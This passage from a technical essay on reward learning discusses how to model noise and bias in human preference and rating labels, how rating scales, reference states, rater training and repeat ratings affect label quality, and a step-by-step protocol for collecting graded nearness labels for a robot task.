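The models so far estimate noise from the labels themselves. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead ask a language model how likely it is that a known bias influenced each choice. They multiply the difference in rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor β, which is how consistently people choose the response with the higher reward. It plays the part of 1/σ in an ordered model. Most developers use one β for all labels, but Horter and colleagues set it for each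 label with

β = 1/(1 + e^−k(θ − D)),

where D is the language model's estimate of the probability of bias, and k and θ control how sharply and at what point β falls.

They tested this on questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before any training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β of 1, and 67.6% after training with varying β.

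The gap is this large because, when two answers have equal scores, each label pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β. Three biased labels therefore outweigh one correct label when all four have the same β, and the correct label wins only if its β is more than three times as large as theirs. The human labels always favour the biased answer, so the information about which answer is right comes entirely from the language model. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the language model's verdicts, which might have worked as well.

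The results for different biases support this reading. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the language model recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for those it recognised little better than chance. The researchers also used known correct answers to tune k and θ. A developer who collects harm ratings has no such answers, and an error shared by the raters and the language model would still receive full weight.

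### Is a richer noise model enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models with parameters for annotators and items could account for much of the inconsistency in preference data, and they consider this the strongest reply to their criticism of that data. For example, they agree that if someone picks one response in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference. But they argue that some labels contain no judgment at all and need different treatment, not just a larger noise term.

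As a point about statistics, the argument is weaker than it sounds. A learner can represent empty answers by assuming that a share π of labels come from a distribution g that has nothing to do with the state:

P(y = k) = (1 − π) P_ordered(y = k) + π g(k).

This model can also explain errors that lean in one direction, which standard noise models handle worst, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. If a fifth of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 are random and average 50, a prompt that deserves a 90 gets an average of 82, and one that deserves a 5 gets 14. Severe prompts look milder than they are, even though no rater meant to be lenient. A learner that estimates π can correct for this if the data include enough repeated ratings to separate random answers from stable differences of opinion.

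Modeling the noise helps much less when nobody has a judgment about a state, because φ returns a number for every input regardless of the noise model. For the friendly reply to "Hello" that one person scored so erratically, that number comes from chance or from what the network learned about other replies. Training will still push the policy to increase the number unless the developer also uses the model's uncertainty, for example by giving no reward for differences that the labels can't support.

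How much this matters depends on the feature. A cup is always some distance from the laptop, so nearness has a true value even when raters are careless, and better noise models and more data should bring estimates closer to it. For "helpful" or "harmful", a developer first has to establish that raters have a view of the item, which is impossible with one label per person, whatever likelihood function is used.

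## How to collect graded labels

A statistical model can correct an error only if the error leaves a trace in the data. A developer can make some errors detectable and prevent others by choosing the rating scale, the examples raters see beforehand and the states they rate twice. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from psychology, medicine and market research, not machine learning.

### How many categories

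A rater with too few categories has to give the same answer to states she can tell apart, and a rater with too many has to make distinctions she can't repeat. For *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated all five on 11 scales, in random order. Ten scales had 2 to 11 categories, and on the eleventh, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

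The researchers also tested how clearly each scale separated the third of people happiest with the service overall from the least happy third. In the table, a higher *t* means a clearer separation.

| Categories | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Separation (*t*) | 19.2 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 23.4 |
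| "Express your feelings adequately" (0–100) | 18 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 73 | 79 |

Raising reliability from 0.86 to 0.94 cuts the share of variance that comes from error from 14% to 6%. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with eight and nine categories. For separation, only the three-point scale was significantly worse than any other. The differences between scales may be larger in practice, because people who answer the same question 11 times in one sitting can carry an answer over from one scale to the next.

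Rounding explains why the gain levels off. If the categories are w points apart on a scale from 0 to 10, rounding adds an error with a variance of about w²/12. A rater whose own noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 points has an error variance of 1.2. With five categories, which are 2.5 points apart, rounding increases that variance by 43%. The increase is 19% with seven categories and 7% with eleven, so a finer scale would help little.

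Reward learning research itself offers little evidence on how many categories to use. One researcher on White and colleagues' team taught a simulated robot best with three to seven classes, but that result comes from a single person. Seven to eleven categories is a sensible default.

### Sliders and verbal labels

A slider avoids rounding and can reduce crowding at the top of the scale, which can be severe on short scales. *Designing questionnaires*, a healthcare survey, found that 80% of answers to a question about nurses fell in the best of three labelled categories, but only 48% were at the top of a scale from 0 to 10. On another question, the gap was much smaller, with 73% in the best of four labelled categories and 67% at the top of the 0 to 10 scale. If harm ratings crowded at the top in the same way, a learner could not learn the differences among the worst items.

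*Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly recorded their feelings in daily life, some with categories and some with a slider. The slider ratings correlated considerably better with separate questionnaires on psychological symptoms and took no longer. The review *Response scale selection in adult pain measures* cites one study in which a slider was more sensitive than four verbal categories and another in which patients more often filled in the slider incorrectly. The pain and hospital comparisons involve only three or four categories, so a slider's advantage over ten or eleven is probably smaller.

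A slider's starting position can also anchor ratings. *Spacetop*, a brain-imaging dataset, used a semicircular scale so that every answer was equally far from the cursor's starting point.

Verbal labels are meant to give raters a shared standard, but words such as "weak", "moderate" and "strong" may not be evenly spaced. To measure the spacing, Green, Shaffer and Gilmore (1993), in *Derivation and evaluation of a semantic scale of oral sensation magnitude*, asked people to rate the strength of such words alongside imagined sensations, such as the sweetness of a banana or the pain of biting one's tongue. They used the ratings to position the words on the *labelled magnitude scale*. A later, general version runs from 0 to 100, with "weak" at 6, "moderate" at 17, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" at 51. The step from moderate to strong is therefore 18 points, compared with 11 from weak to moderate.

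These positions apply to sensations, so a developer labeling a harm scale would have to measure where "mild" and "severe" fall in the same way, using examples of harm.

Even when words are well placed on a scale, they can mean different intensities to different people. According to *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, someone who tastes bitterness intensely may use "strong" for a more intense taste than someone who barely notices it. To address this, the general version of the scale puts "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind" at the top, so that people judge a taste against all their experience, not only other tastes. Ratings still differ widely, and *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications* cites ratings of a single quinine solution ranging from 8.7 to 90. Some of that spread is probably real, since people's genes affect how bitter things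 taste, but we can't tell how much from the ratings alone.

### Reference states and vignettes

Fixed reference states are meant to reduce drift and differences in how people use the scale. Psychologists have developed a demanding version called *constrained scaling*. People first learn a standard scale by rating tones of one pitch and being told the correct number after each. They then rate something new without feedback, but every other trial is a standard tone with feedback to keep them calibrated.

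*Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling* (2015) compares constrained scaling with ordinary magnitude estimation. The average power-law exponent for loudness ranged from 0.30 to 0.93 across 39 ordinary experiments, and from 0.47 to 0.59 across four laboratories that used constrained scaling. Much of the agreement between those laboratories comes from the procedure itself, because participants were given the correct answers for the tones being compared.

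Judgments without feedback are a better test. In earlier work that the paper reviews, eight people trained on tones then rated the brightness of lights, and each had an exponent very near 0.3. When trained people rated how happy they would be to win various sums of money, their exponents ran from 0.06 to 0.39. The training made people's ratings of a simple sensation agree, but not their ratings of money. Nobody knows how much their happiness really differed, but if the training had only taught people to produce similar numbers, their exponents for money would have been similar too.

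A developer can copy the procedure for nearness because she can measure the distance and tell raters the correct number. Harmfulness has no correct number, so reference examples would teach raters the judgment of whoever scored them.

*Anchoring vignettes* are an alternative that needs no correct answers. Survey researchers write a few short descriptions of cases, ask everyone to rate them, and interpret each person's other answers relative to those ratings. Despite the name, the vignettes are not meant to pull ratings towards a number. Suppose Ana rates three vignettes, each a more harmful message than the last, 2, 5 and 8, and Ben rates them 5, 6 and 7. Both then give a new message a 7. Ben's rating puts the new message level with the worst vignette, while Ana's puts it two thirds of the way from the middle vignette to the worst.

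This works if both people see the same amount of harm in each vignette, and each rates vignettes and real messages by the same standard. If they rank the vignettes in different orders, the first condition probably doesn't hold, perhaps because they understand "harmful" differently. The method comes from surveys, where people mostly rate their own health or circumstances. A labelling project has an advantage here because its vignettes can be ordinary items from the dataset.

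### Practice and order

Practice over the full range makes ratings depend less on which states come first. In a study of bitter medicines, *Variation in TAS2R receptor genes explains differential bitterness of two common antibiotics*, participants practised on 15 imagined or remembered sensations, not all of them tastes. The instructions told them to use the whole line and to rate a sample's intensity regardless of how much they liked it. A developer who wants to know how near the cup is, rather than how worrying that is, could give a similar instruction.

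Range–frequency theory predicts how much such practice can achieve. In the earlier example of a robot that learned to keep its distance, a nearness of 5 was rated 3.1 in one batch and 10 in the other. Fixing the ends of the range at 0 and 10 in both batches would have changed these ratings to 3.75 and 7.5, shrinking the gap from 6.9 points to about 3.8. The remaining gap comes from the state's different rank in each batch, so to reduce it the developer has to keep the mix of near and far states similar from batch to batch.

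Giving each rater a separate random order spreads the effects of tiredness across items, as well as turning most carry-over into noise. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that a fixed order always gives the same items to tired raters. They knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reward learning. In the constrained-scaling experiments, the average exponent for the standard tones fell from 0.56 to 0.49 over sessions of half an hour to an hour. The experimenters suspect fatigue or boredom, which would make ratings noisier and so flatten the fitted curve.

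### Fitting the raters to the model

A developer can try to make people's answers fit the learner's model instead of making the model more realistic. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Participants learned the rules of a simple game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains or loses small amounts on the way. They then chose between pairs of short paths.

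Learning algorithms usually assume that people prefer the path with the higher *partial return*, the sum of rewards along it. But people may instead prefer the path with less *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination can do better on partial return but worse on regret. The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other.

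- They displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced.
- They taught people to calculate one of the quantities and to choose by it, with feedback on 12 practice pairs. The question then named the quantity, for example by asking which path had the highest "score so far".
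- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how many choices the intended model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
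|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then choices in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity and training them both had large effects. The new question helped only with partial return. In a version of the game with random events, neither of two new questions significantly improved the fit to its intended model. A better fit didn't guarantee a better reward. Rewards learned from the influenced choices led to near-optimal driving more often in most conditions, but not after partial-return training in the original game. The researchers attribute this exception to the difficulty of identifying the reward with that model.

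Results from the smaller experiments need to be interpreted cautiously. Each group in the training experiment had only ten people, who made about 500 choices in total, so a few unusual participants could shift the result. The researchers also replaced people who failed a test of comprehension and attention. They dropped 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training.

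A more basic worry is that training may change people's judgments as well as how they express them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they try to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. If the interventions had simply taught people the game's rewards better, they argue, the same group's choices should have fitted both models best. In the main experiments, each model instead had its best fit with the group steered towards it. They accept that people may still have learned somewhat more about the rewards.

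This reply works for the game, where the experimenters set the rewards and participants had no values of their own to lose, but it doesn't settle the question for harmfulness. A survey after the training experiment asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. The partial-return group apparently kept its own view but answered by a different rule, so its labels no longer reflected its judgment.

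That is a problem only if the raters, rather than the developer, should define the feature. Training raters to ignore height corrects a misunderstanding if the developer wants horizontal distance. But if she wants to know what people consider harmful, training them to count only physical injury replaces their answer with hers. She can measure the change by having raters judge the same 20 items before and after training.

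### Measuring reliability inside the dataset

Each rater's noise can be measured by having them rate some items twice without telling them, with the repeats spaced far enough apart to limit the effect of memory. With n repeated pairs, the estimated standard deviation of the noise has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 22% for 10 pairs and 7% for 100. Ten repeats per person are therefore enough to estimate the overall noise of a team of ten, but too few to justify dismissing any one rater. If the second ratings are higher on average, the raters' standard has drifted. If the two ratings in a pair differ more late in the session than early on, the raters are probably getting tired.

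For text, reworded duplicates test whether ratings depend on the phrasing. Rewording can change the meaning, so other people should first confirm that the two versions are equivalent. The developer then compares the rating differences between reworded pairs with those between exact repeats. If the differences have a variance of 4.4 for reworded pairs and 2.4 for exact repeats, the extra 2.0 comes from the wording, or from changes of meaning that the checkers missed. For a scene with a cup, the developer can avoid such changes by mirroring the scene, which leaves the distance exactly the same.

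Shared items can show whether low ratings come from a strict rater or a mild set of states only if the dataset records who rated each item, when, and in which batch. Maurer and colleagues found that none of the annotation datasets they examined included batch identifiers, and that researchers can't always reconstruct them.

Ignoring who rated what also makes results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how many raters per item are needed to compare two AI models reliably. Accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number from 40 to 100 in one dataset. In another, modelling separate groups of raters for each batch raised it from 9 to 20.

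### One rating of 1,000 states or four ratings of 250

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 ratings. If she wants to train a feature function, she should usually spread them over 1,000 states. Let E be the variance of a single rating's error, and U the variance of whatever is peculiar to a state and beyond the reach of the learner's model. With n ratings per state and B ratings in total, the variance of the model's fitted parameters is roughly proportional to

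(U + E/n)/(B/n) = (nU + E)/B.

More ratings per state never reduce this. If U is 0.5 and E is 2, the numerator is 2.5 with one rating per state and 4 with four. The model then learns only as much from 250 states with four ratings each as it would from 625 states with one rating each. If U is zero, the two designs are equal on this measure, but 1,000 states cover more combinations of distance, height and angle.

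Four ratings per state are better than one when individual labels matter, as in a test set, a set of reference states or a decision about a limit. Suppose the limit is a nearness of 5 and a state's true nearness is 6. With an error variance of 2, a single rating falls below the limit 24% of the time, and the average of four independent ratings does so 8% of the time. Averaging four ratings would also raise a reliability of 0.75 to 0.92, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The four ratings should come from different people, since one person's strictness would not average out.

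Existing evidence mostly fits this division. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three datasets of emotion labels to study predictions of how a panel of people would label an item. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions only 32–38% as much as the first extra label.

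For evaluation, whether to collect more ratings per item or label more items depends on the measure. The simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) compare two models against human ratings. More ratings per item worked better when the measure was the average size of a model's errors, and more items worked better when it was the number of items on which each model won. Even with 1,000 items, getting a significant result from average error size took at least 25 raters per item.

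A developer with one rating per state can't tell U from E, so she doesn't know how noisy her labels are. A mixed design avoids this while still needing only one rating for most states. For example, she could collect one rating for each of 800 states and four ratings for each of another 50.

### A protocol for the cup and the laptop

In the plan below, ten raters give 100 ratings each. These numbers are a starting point, and a pilot with two or three people should come first.

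1. The developer defines the feature. Nearness is 10 when the cup is directly above the laptop and falls evenly to 0 at a horizontal distance of 30 centimetres. She asks, "Looking straight down at the table, how near is the cup to the laptop?" The question leaves out "too near", which would bring in the raters' views about risk.
2. She offers 11 categories from 0 to 10, with words at both ends and no answer selected in advance.
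3. Each rater practises on 12 states that cover the whole range and sees the correct answer after each. Some of them show a cup high above the laptop, because people who judge straight-line distance go wrong there.
4. Each rater then judges 80 states that nobody else sees, 10 that everyone sees, and 10 repeats of her own earlier states. The developer draws the 80 states at random from the same mix of distances and heights for everyone. In total, the 1,000 ratings cover 810 states.
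5. Every rater gets her own random order, with at least 30 other states between a state and its repeat. After every 20 ratings, the screen shows three reference states with nearness 0, 5 and 10. The developer records the rater, the batch, the position in the order and the time taken.
6. Before training anything, she checks the repeats. If the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.1, the raters are as consistent as people who rate pictures. If it is 2 or more, she looks for a fault in the images or the question before she buys more labels.
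7. She uses the ten shared states to estimate how strict each rater is. With noise of 1.1, each estimate has a standard error of about a third of a point, so she should not correct differences much smaller than that.
8. She measures the real distance in about 40 states and plots the ratings against true nearness. If the curve bends, she models the bend or converts the labels. If high cups get lower ratings than low cups at the same horizontal distance, she rewrites the instructions and collects those ratings again, because no curve between rating and distance would fit both.
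9. When the robot improves and she needs a new batch, the same raters judge the ten shared states again, along with enough older states to keep the mix similar. Noise alone would give the change in the shared states' average a standard error of about 0.16 points. If the average rises by 0.8, the raters' standard has moved, and she has to link the two batches before pooling them.

For harmfulness, the developer has no true distance to use in steps 3 and 8. She can replace the correct answers in practice with vignettes that raters score, and check the spacing of the scale by asking how much more harmful one message is than another. Neither substitute shows whether the raters are right, so she also has to ask some of them to explain their scores, as the interviewers did with the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries.
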